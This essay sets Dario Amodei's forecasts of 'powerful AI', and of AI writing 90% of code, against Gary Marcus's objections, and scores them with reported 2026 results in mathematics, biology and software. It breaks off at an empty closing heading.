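# Gary Marcus against Dario Amodei's forecasts of rapid AI progress

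## What Amodei forecast in "Machines of Loving Grace" and after

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners could arrive as early as 2026, and he has repeated versions of that forecast since. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied that no such AI would arrive by 2026 or 2027. Their disagreement over dates stems from an older argument about what kind of machine could do such work.

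Amodei came to AI from biology, with a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and postdoctoral research at Stanford's medical school, according to EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024). He later worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, where he became vice president of research and helped to develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. These were early large language models (LLMs), the kind of system at the core of Claude and ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that engineers train to predict text. Amodei described what came next at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, transcribed in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. In 2019 and 2020, he and some colleagues saw that AI systems got better at all kinds of cognitive tasks when trained with more computation and data, even if the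 algorithms stayed fairly simple. This is called scaling. The group measured the trend on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that it would still hold at $10 billion. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, feeling that its leaders did not take building such a technology safely seriously enough, and co-founded Anthropic.

Most of his forecasting depends on that trend, which he does not treat as a law. In podcast remarks from November 2024, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2024), Amodei called the scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on their continuing but was "not certain of that".

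Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued against that view for most of his career. He began by studying how children learn language. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he argued that the neural networks of the day could not reliably learn abstract rules, which apply to any item, including ones the learner has never met. In one of his examples, a network learned to copy binary numbers from even examples only, then failed on odd numbers because none of its training examples ended in 1. A child or a one-line computer program can copy both. Marcus wants to keep neural networks but combine them with explicit rules, programs or logic, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI. Through several generations of larger networks, he has maintained that size alone will not supply what is missing.

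### The definition of powerful AI

The forecast that set off the dispute is a small part of *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay Amodei published on his own website about the good that advanced AI might do. He wrote that such AI "could come as early as 2026", and in the same sentence that there were "ways it could take much longer". He offered no argument for this timing, and for the rest of the essay he assumed that advanced AI would arrive "reasonably soon".

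He was much more careful about what would arrive. He avoids the usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, because he finds it imprecise and laden with hype. He prefers "powerful AI", and gave it six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult codebases from scratch.
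- It has every interface that a person working remotely has (text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, the internet) and can act through them, for instance by ordering materials or directing experiments. It does all this more skilfully than the most capable humans in the world.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and carries them out on its own, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would.
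- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world or other software may slow them down.
- The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or together on one, as human colleagues do.

His summary of the whole was a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

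A system has to meet all six parts of the definition to count, and the second is probably harder to meet than the first, the Nobel comparison, which gets more attention. A model could prove a famous theorem and still fail the definition because it handles a long, untidy office project worse than a good human does. Amodei also gave no resolution criteria, the stated conditions under which a forecast counts as right or wrong. He named no test for "most relevant fields" and no judge for the novels, so two honest readers could look at the same system and disagree about whether it counts as powerful AI.

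### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in five to ten

The essay's best-known claim is Amodei's "basic prediction" that AI would afterwards compress the progress human biologists would have made in the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years. He called this the "compressed 21st century".

He reached the number through a series of acknowledged guesses. He estimated that perhaps one discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and gave CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines as examples. He thought a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back more than slow experiments do. The same few people tend to make them, often on scrappy projects that few others believed in, and often years later than they could have. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see its use as a general gene editor.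 Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so a large enough workforce could work on them at the same time. Amodei guessed that millions of virtual biologists would raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. At ten times the usual pace, 5 to 10 years would produce 50 to 100 years' worth of progress.

Amodei thought there were limits to what intelligence could do. Cells grow at their own speed, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so he was "very skeptical" of getting a century of progress in one year. He argued that clinical trials are slow largely because they have to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. Trials of drugs with large effects go faster, and regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines in nine months.

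Amodei's argument is weakest on talent. The fact that a discovery could have come earlier is decent evidence that research could move faster, but much weaker evidence that there are ten times as many discoveries of the same quality to be made. Amodei supported the tenfold claim mainly with his "general experience as a biologist".

He listed the results he expected from this compression: reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, the elimination of most cancer, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, cures for most genetic disease, and better treatment for most other ailments. Later in the essay, he added that most mental illness can probably be cured. He warned that the list was not based on a rigorous method and would "almost certainly prove wrong in the details".

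Amodei's most startling forecast is a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years. He reasoned that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75, so another doubling in a compressed 21st would be "on trend". He conceded that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, and that slowing ageing would take quite different interventions. The argument also depends on a full 100 years of progress, because the trend he cited does not yield a doubling in 50 years, the lower end of his range.

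### When the five to ten years begin

Amodei's biology forecasts count from the arrival of powerful AI, which he defined as "the threshold at which the 5-10 year clock starts counting". If powerful AI arrives in 2027, the forecasts are for 2032 to 2037, rather than the 2029 to 2034 they would be if counted from the essay's publication in 2024.

Amodei once made the same calculation himself, asking readers to imagine the whole list achieved "7-12 years from now", which he said would fit "an aggressive AI timeline". Counted from October 2024, that range runs from late 2031 to late 2036. Subtracting the 5 to 10 years puts the arrival of powerful AI in late 2026, his earliest date.

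So nobody can score the biology forecasts in December 2026. If powerful AI never comes, they will not strictly have failed, because they depend on its arrival. The lifespan forecast is even harder to score, because Amodei allowed in a footnote that humanity might double the human lifespan within the period and not yet know it.

Some coverage kept the condition. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* placed the medical advances within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI being developed, and included the "much longer" hedge in its headline. Other reports dropped the condition, most visibly after Amodei spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade* counted the decade from the day he spoke. In the remarks quoted in the same article, Amodei was more tentative and gave a longer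 timeline. He guessed that 100 years of biological progress could happen in five or ten "if we really get this AI stuff right", called a doubled lifespan over a century of ordinary progress "not at all crazy", and concluded that with AI "we may be able to get that in five to ten years". He put the enabling technologies two or three years away, which makes the window roughly 2032 to 2038.

Gizmodo's substantive objection applies whichever year the forecast is counted from. The article cited S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois at Chicago, who has complained of exaggerated claims about radical life extension and thinks that life expectancy may have a hard limit. If Olshansky is right, the 20th century's gains are a poor guide to future ones, because they came from a source that has largely run out.

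### How the date and the confidence moved

Amodei began qualifying the 2026 date in the same month he published the essay. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Thinks AI May Outsmart Most Humans By 2026* (2024) dates his interview with Bloomberg to 18 October 2024. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said in the interview that 2026 was the earliest powerful AI could arrive, not necessarily the most likely date. He said he could tell a story in which "it doesn't happen for 100 years", but he "would certainly bet in favor of this decade".

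Three months later in Davos, Amodei went further, guessing that by 2026 or 2027 "we will have" AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". This was the closest he came in that period to saying outright what will happen by a given year, though he still called it a guess. The standard is lower than the essay's because the systems need only beat almost all humans, not Nobel Prize winners, but it is also broader, covering "almost all things" rather than "most relevant fields". According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he added that he had become "more confident" over the previous three to six months.

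At the Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, where he also forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, Amodei said that in another two, three, "maybe four years", we "will get to" models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields and able to do anything a person can do on a computer. He put his confidence in this at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". In the other 20 or 30 percent, he said, the technology might stop advancing within months, and people would spend the next ten years laughing at him.

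In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeated the six-part definition of powerful AI. He saw "a decent chance" of it arriving in one to two years and "a very strong chance" in the next few, but wrote that it could also be "considerably further out". He also wrote that if the exponential trend continues, which he said was not certain, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI beats humans at essentially everything. His new reason for expecting fast progress was that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, and so helping to build its successors. In a footnote, he cited the evaluation group METR's finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do, with 50% reliability, work that takes a human about four hours, which was still short of the days or weeks in his definition.

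Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) combined Amodei's forecasts into a "strong belief" that "within a year or two, we will face" the country of geniuses. Amodei's strong belief was about the next few years, and he had claimed only a decent chance of it happening within a year or two.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses" at about 90% within ten years and roughly 50/50 within one to three years. By June he had gone a little further, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI was "likely" if the scaling laws held for only "a year or two longer".

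The table turns these statements into calendar years. The last column simply adds his 5 to 10 years.

| When he said it | Arrival of powerful AI, with his hedge | Years implied | Biology forecasts due |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, essay | Could be as early as 2026, could take much longer | 2026 or later | 2031–2036 or later |
| October 2024, Bloomberg | Would bet on this decade | 2026 to about 2030 | 2031 to about 2040 |
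| January 2025, Davos | Guess: 2026 or 2027 (for a looser definition) | 2026–2027 | 2031–2037 |
| March 2025, CFR | Two, three, maybe four years; 70 or 80 percent | 2027–2029 | 2032–2039 |
| January 2026, essay | Decent chance in one to two years | 2027 to early 2028 | 2032 to early 2038 |
| February 2026, Patel interview | Roughly 50/50 on one to three years; about 90% within ten | 2027 to early 2029; by early 2036 | 2032 to early 2039; by early 2046 |
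| June 2026, essay | Likely, if scaling holds a year or two longer | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Mid-2032 to mid-2038 |

The earliest arrival date in Amodei's forecasts has moved later. In January 2026 he presented "1–2 years away" as what he had written in 2024, but the same phrase, used fifteen months later, points to 2027 at the earliest. The latest date in his nearer-term forecasts has hardly moved, though he has become less confident in it. In March 2025 he gave a 70 or 80 percent chance of arrival by March 2029, and eleven months later he gave about even odds for nearly the same date. If he were merely pushing his forecast back each year, both the earliest and latest dates would have moved. The March 2025 and February 2026 forecasts are the easiest to hold him to, since each has a probability and an outer limit.

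Amodei's language has hardened more on medicine than on AI itself. In September 2026 he was still saying that AI "could" help to cure most diseases within five to ten years, as Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) quotes him as saying, in a November video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". This time Amodei himself left out the condition. The date is consistent with his 2024 essay if powerful AI arrives very soon, but the content is harder to reconcile with it. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) noted that in the essay he had allowed for some cancers to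 persist, had promised prevention of Alzheimer's while doubting that existing damage could be undone, and had mentioned only better treatment for heart disease.

*Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Karl Lauterbach, a physician and former German health minister, was among those who called the new timeline impossible. According to TechSpot, the experts' main reason was the length of clinical trials. This objection is strong for Alzheimer's, because researchers testing a preventive drug have to wait to see who falls ill. Amodei had written in 2024 that long-term outcome studies in humans can take decades.

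## Marcus's argument that Nobel-level AI would not arrive by 2026 or 2027

Marcus argued against the Nobel forecast in a short Substack post, *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*. He wrote it in about March 2025, judging by his reference to a remark that Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, had just made to Politico. Willison linked to that interview on 8 March.

Marcus opened with an invented quotation, "We should stop training scientists now", on the grounds that AI will obviously do better than Nobel laureates within three years. He explained later in the piece that it was a composite, modelled on a 2016 remark about radiologists by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and that he had Amodei, Clark and the physicist Max Tegmark in mind. None of the three proposed to stop training anyone in the passages Marcus quoted.

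Marcus also overstated Amodei's certainty by writing that he had "promised us" Nobel-level AI as early as 2026, although Amodei's essay had hedged the date. Marcus could have cited firmer statements, including Amodei's guess in Davos and Clark's remark to Politico that such systems "will be built" in late 2026 or early 2027.

Marcus wrote on related subjects from October to December 2024, but no post by him about "Machines of Loving Grace" itself turns up from those months. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, he discussed that October's prizes for AI researchers and said that one was, as far as he could tell, the first Nobel for neurosymbolic AI. LLMs, he wrote, had brought "no robust solution to solving any particular problem with great reliability". The website Mind Matters reported that at the end of the month he attacked Elon Musk's forecast that AI might do anything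 a human can within a year or two, and repeated an offer to bet Musk a million dollars. In December, according to Mind Matters, he took remarks by the heads of Microsoft and Google about slowing gains as a sign that the truth was coming out.

The argument of the March 2025 post has four premises:

1. Confident forecasts of this kind have failed before.
2. The first 80% of a problem is easy, and the last 20% is often very hard.
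3. Nobel-calibre science needs sound logic, reliable causal reasoning and originality, and the AI of the day had a firm grasp of none of them.
4. Even in the best AI-assisted research, people still choose the goals, so AI will help scientists and not replace them.

Marcus concluded from these that AI systems were very unlikely to "conceive of and execute Nobel-caliber work on their own" in the next few years. He called the opposite view "absurd beyond words", but gave no probability or end date for his own. He also worried that the Trump administration's cost-cutters would use such forecasts to justify cuts to scientific institutions.

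### Failed forecasts and the last 20 percent

Marcus supported the first premise with two cases. Hinton had said that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, but nine years later Marcus knew of no radiologist that AI had replaced. Musk had said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in about fifteen months, but it did not.

This is a decent reason to start from doubt when someone in the industry names a year, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because Marcus chose cases that had failed. In the radiology case, Hinton forecast what the software would be able to do, and Marcus answered with what had happened to the jobs, which also depend on regulators, hospitals and patients. Missed dates also mostly support predicting a later date. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, a longer post from about 5 March 2025, Marcus complained that most parts of the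 United States still had no working driverless cars, which implies that some parts did. He accepted that AGI would eventually arrive too, writing that "we will get there someday".

The second premise, his 80:20 rule, explains why demonstrations mislead people. Engineers can fairly quickly build a car that handles 80% of driving, then spend many years on the rest. But the rule doesn't specify how long the rest will take, and how much the rest matters depends on the task. A driverless car has to get nearly every trip right, but a system that searches for proofs can fail most of the time and still be very useful if someone can tell its successes from its failures.

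Mathematics in October 2026 was an extreme example of an unreliable system producing valuable results. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from across the subject. It had given its model about 4,000, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The company counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is roughly 234 problems, or 6% of those it posed. It had solved special cases of another 27%. A car that completed only 6% of its trips would be unusable, but Leech and colleagues thought this was perhaps the biggest single day in the history of mathematics.

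Ordinary professional work is more like driving, and the 80:20 rule has fit it well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. No model met the standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. An average of 82% with no task finished to standard is very close to what Marcus described.

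### Logic, causes and originality

The third premise was a fair description of AI when Marcus wrote it. He noted that models still could not reliably solve river-crossing puzzles, in which a traveller must ferry items across in the right order. In the Klein post he listed four abilities that AGI would need and AI lacked: applying abstractions to new cases, however different from the training examples; reasoning over those abstractions; keeping track of individuals without inventing facts about them; and understanding complex sentence structure and meaning. He had published the same list in 2001. As evidence that AI lacked the first ability, he cited a study in which OpenAI's o1-mini failed to multiply very long numbers, which any good calculator can do. A few weeks later, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed to leading models' poor scores on the new USA Math Olympiad, as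 Mind Matters reported.

Marcus saw three possible futures. All four problems might be solved almost at once, some might take much longer than others, or AGI might be impossible. He thought the second was by far the most plausible, and wrote that AI replacing the best humans in a few years was "not going to happen."

By mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In February 2026, experts gave AI a week to solve ten research problems. Howlett (2026) concluded in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians".

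On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a simple estimate. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Two organisations that work on Lean endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

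In October OpenAI had already released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Kagan-Kans (2026) reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. The proof settled half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

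The broadest measure comes from *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), which ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. djbinder called frontier systems "superhuman" at finding solutions to open problems.

So the premise no longer holds for logic. The checking software can't account for all of the success, because only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and fourteen that needed repairs, together fewer than one in twenty, and they regard repairs as normal in frontier mathematics. One could still argue that a language model paired with a proof checker is a neurosymbolic system. That would support Marcus's theory of how AI will advance but not his forecast, because his premise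 was about "current AI" in general and Amodei's definition doesn't specify an architecture.

Marcus conceded a little of this in May 2026, after an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing belief about one of Paul Erdős's geometry problems. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026), subtitled "Always read the fine print", he called the result "Clearly impressive". The titles of his newsletter posts from 14 October into November are mostly about markets and company finances, and none is about mathematics. No comment by him on the Riemann proof has been found.

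Mathematics hardly tests causal reasoning, though, because proving a theorem doesn't require working out what causes what. There is also no Nobel Prize for mathematics, although Leech and colleagues put at least three of the October results at the level of the Fields Medal, the nearest equivalent. The sciences that do have a Nobel depend on finding causes in messy data and on experiments that can mislead.

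The best-known candidate there is much weaker. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. By early October, nobody knew what it did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. Even by Anthropic's account, the agents had found a pattern in existing data but had not explained it.

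Originality is the hardest of the three to judge. Brute search might explain success at finding counterexamples, but djbinder found that these made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. The mathematician Roman Sauer found one of his favourite techniques in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". He called both solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Sauer introduced the story with a saying that mathematicians, too, have only a few tricks and apply them again and again, which offers a reply to the objection that the model merely reused his idea.

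But Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's Astra model "isn’t building new branches of mathematics", as The Algorithmic Bridge reported. The experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that it did not properly credit the human work it rests on. On the research tasks in Epoch AI's test, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

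That last failing may matter most, because a scientist who can't tell a good idea from a poor one will waste years. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. When Wang (2026) repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one below it. With so few pairs, scores can vary by about ten points either way by luck, so these results don't show that models' judgement is getting worse. But there is no sign that it is improving as fast as their ability to find proofs, though the test covers only one field, in which experts often disagree.

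### Who chooses the problem

Marcus expected AI to be valuable to future Nobel laureates, much as databases and calculators had been. In the fourth premise, he distinguished this kind of help from choosing research goals, which people still did even with Google's AI co-scientist, the best example he knew of.

People still chose the problems that AI models worked on in 2026. OpenAI's staff gave their model its 4,000 problems. Alpöge had been drawn to the Riemann hypothesis since his student days and, by his own account, guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that in July he had used a Claude Fable model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra, after the Chicago mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested the problem.

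The comparison with calculators no longer fits well. In both the Riemann argument and the October results, people chose the goal, but AI did much of the work that used to make a mathematician famous. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the Riemann argument, and calculators don't suggest steps in proofs. The October results needed even less human help once someone had posed the problem. Leech and colleagues reported an estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation on average.

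People may also keep the job of understanding the results. Alpöge's proof runs to about 17 million lines of code. His attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in them could do all sorts of new things, but added that AI might take over that task too. Experts have, however, unpacked one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

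The fourth premise can be true even if Amodei's forecast is correct, because his definition of powerful AI does not include choosing the research goals. Marcus denied that AI would both conceive and execute Nobel-calibre work, which is a more ambitious standard, and he has been right so far. Anthropic's more recent forecast is closer to Marcus's position than Clark's earlier one was. In May 2026, Clark said that AI would work with humans on a Nobel-winning discovery within 12 months, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Will Help Make a Nobel Prize-Winning Discovery Within a Year* (2026) reported.

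### Powerful AI against its definition in December 2026

No system met all six parts of Amodei's definition by 5 December 2026. The verdicts below are necessarily rough, because he set no tests.

| Property of powerful AI | December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Partly met | AI proves famous open theorems, but its best-known biological discovery is disputed and unexplained |
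| Every interface a remote worker has, with more skill than the best humans | Partly met | Models can use the interfaces, but none met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Partly met | Agents do this when the goal is exact and a computer can check it; loosely specified work still defeats them |
| Controls tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Met, on a weak reading | A model that writes and runs code can operate any instrument with a software interface |
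| Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Partly met | The speed is there for some tasks; Amodei expected the numbers by about 2027 |
| Copies work separately or together | Met | OpenAI's model took on thousands of separate problems; about 950 Claude agents shared one search |

The best evidence for Amodei's forecast on long tasks is in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes dozens of Claude agents working for 11 days under one researcher to write a computer-checked version of a known proof. Employees rarely get assignments that exact. Amodei expected the computing clusters needed to run the forecast number of copies in about 2027, according to Fortune (2026), so a shortfall in 2026 is consistent with his forecast.

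Marcus was therefore right that powerful AI would not arrive in 2026, barring a great surprise in the last few weeks of the year, and 2027 is still open. But he was right mostly because of parts of the definition that he left out. He quoted only the comparison with Nobel Prize winners from both Amodei and Clark. In the passage that Willison reproduced, Clark also said that these systems would navigate every interface and reason on their own over complex tasks for long periods. The models of December 2026 fall short most clearly on that duller, more office-like work.

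## Whether AI came to write 90% of the code

By 2026, AI had advanced further in programming than in any other office work, and the deadline for Amodei's forecast about programming came early enough to check it. He made the forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, when the interviewer asked how AI would affect employment. According to CFR's transcript, Amodei thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all" of it.

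Right after making the forecast, Amodei said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, settle its overall design, fit it to code that others had written and judge whether it was secure. He expected AI to make people more productive as long as they had such work to do. But he also said, without giving a date, that eventually "all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems", and that the same would happen in every industry.

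Amodei made one fairly firm forecast, due between June and September 2025, and raised one possibility for March 2026. As with powerful AI, he gave no resolution criteria. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it, though nothing in the remark limits it to Anthropic's. Reporters mostly took him to mean everyone's code. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, wrote that Amodei predicted AI would write 90% of "all the code produced" within three to six months.

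### What Marcus wrote about AI coding

In 2024 Marcus had disputed a different claim, that generative AI would make programmers ten times as productive. He cited two recent studies, one of 800 programmers that found little improvement and more bugs, and another that found a 26% gain for junior developers but only "marginal gains" for senior ones. Marcus argued that a tenfold gain requires a deep conceptual understanding of the problem, and that generative AI lacks this. He advised programmers to use it to type faster and to do the thinking themselves.

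Eight days before Amodei's forecast, in *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork’s Kevin Roose*, Marcus (2025) criticised a New York Times columnist who had built small apps by describing them to an AI (vibe coding). One of the apps suggested lunches from a photo of the fridge. Marcus found much the same program already on the web, so he doubted that the AI had built anything new. He applied his 80:20 rule and added that debugging a program is often much harder than writing it, and that maintaining it years later is harder still. A novice who can't read the code can't do either.

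Marcus responded to the forecast within days. In *AI Coding Fantasy meets Pac-Man*, he wrote that Amodei had "triumphantly claimed (without evidence)" that AI would write nearly all code within a year, which leaves out Amodei's "may". As counter-evidence, Marcus cited a test in which a Guardian reporter asked seven people to recreate the 1980 arcade game Pac-Man with AI tools, with poor results. He accepted that most trained programmers would soon use AI as a "souped-up version of autocomplete". But he didn't think it could replace an understanding of debugging, system design or what clients want, and he called the idea that coders were on their way out "absurd".

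Most of this does not address the forecast. Amodei had just said that programmers would still specify, design and check for security, which is close to Marcus's own list, and a beginner's trouble with Pac-Man is weak evidence about how much code AI will write for professionals. They disagreed over these little islands of human work, which Amodei expected AI to take eventually and Marcus expected people to hold for a long time. Marcus did not discuss the 90% figure or its deadline in that post, and no later post in which he judges the forecast has turned up. In the autumn of 2025, his *Is vibe coding dying?* pointed to data showing that use of vibe-coding tools had been falling for months. He was again writing about amateurs, repeating that what they built with these tools would "never be remotely reliable" as a substitute for the work of engineering teams.

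### The score at six, twelve and twenty-one months

The forecast was wrong for the world's code in September 2025. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive had put AI's share of the company's code at about 30%. The software company Sonar later surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Claude, which is made by Amodei's company, gave the forecast an F when The Information asked it for a grade at the deadline.

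Amodei defended the forecast more narrowly that autumn, telling Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. "On many teams", Amodei replied, "not uniformly".

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* is the most careful check of that defence. Redwood, an AI safety research group, agreed to judge the forecast by Anthropic alone and asked how much of the company's merged code AI had written. Merged code is code added to a shared code base, unlike scripts that are run once and thrown away. Partly from private conversations with Anthropic staff, Redwood estimated the share at about 50% across the company and about 90% on a minority of teams. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if throwaway scripts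 were included. Redwood concluded that the forecast had failed on the usual way of counting, and that Amodei should have said so.

Redwood also estimated how late Amodei's forecast would come true. His "three to six months" suggests a middle guess of about four and a half months, and Redwood now expected 90% to take nine to fifteen months, which meant between December 2025 and June 2026. That is two or three times as long as Amodei's middle guess, but a much smaller error than the 50% figure suggests.

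Anthropic's next public figures fit that estimate. Boris Cherny runs Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which is a language model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps. In January 2026 he wrote that he had not edited a line of code by hand for over two months and that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-written. But *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson put the company-wide figure between 70% and 90%. The spokesperson's range is safer to use, since Cherny was making a casual remark about a product he leads.

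In March 2026, when Amodei's twelve months were up, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code, but perhaps not yet "essentially all" of it. Evidence from elsewhere was mixed. A study in *Science* that January estimated that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, though its data predated publication. The technology blog Daring Fireball had expected to laugh at the forecast on its anniversary, but its post *Claim Chowder* (2026) instead said that AI might well be generating 90% or more of all new lines of code. That is possible if the total includes the many small programs that nobody would have written by hand, but the post gave no count.

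By December 2026 the forecast had almost certainly come true at Anthropic. The company reported in a post on recursive self-improvement that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If they typed no more code by hand than before, AI wrote at least seven of every eight lines, or 87.5%. Cherny and others had stopped typing code altogether, which would push AI's share past 90%.

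No equivalent figure exists for the industry. Google said in April 2026 that 75% of its new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn. The average employer's share was very probably lower, since Google builds its own frontier models. Google may not publish many more such figures, because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the percentage had lost its relevance and that the company now tracks productivity and quality, as Fraga (2026) reported in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA*.

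| What "90% of the code" might mean | September 2025 | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code, everywhere | Wrong | Very probably wrong | Unmeasured, probably not yet |
| All lines generated, everywhere | Unmeasured | Possible | Likely, but nobody has counted |
| Merged code at Anthropic | Wrong, about 50% | Close, perhaps met | Almost certainly met |
| All useful code at Anthropic, with throwaway scripts | Perhaps met | Very probably met | Almost certainly met |
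| Software work done without a person | Not met | Not met | Not met |

Amodei never forecast the last row for those dates, but many of his critics and some of his admirers argued as if he had.

### Why share is not speed

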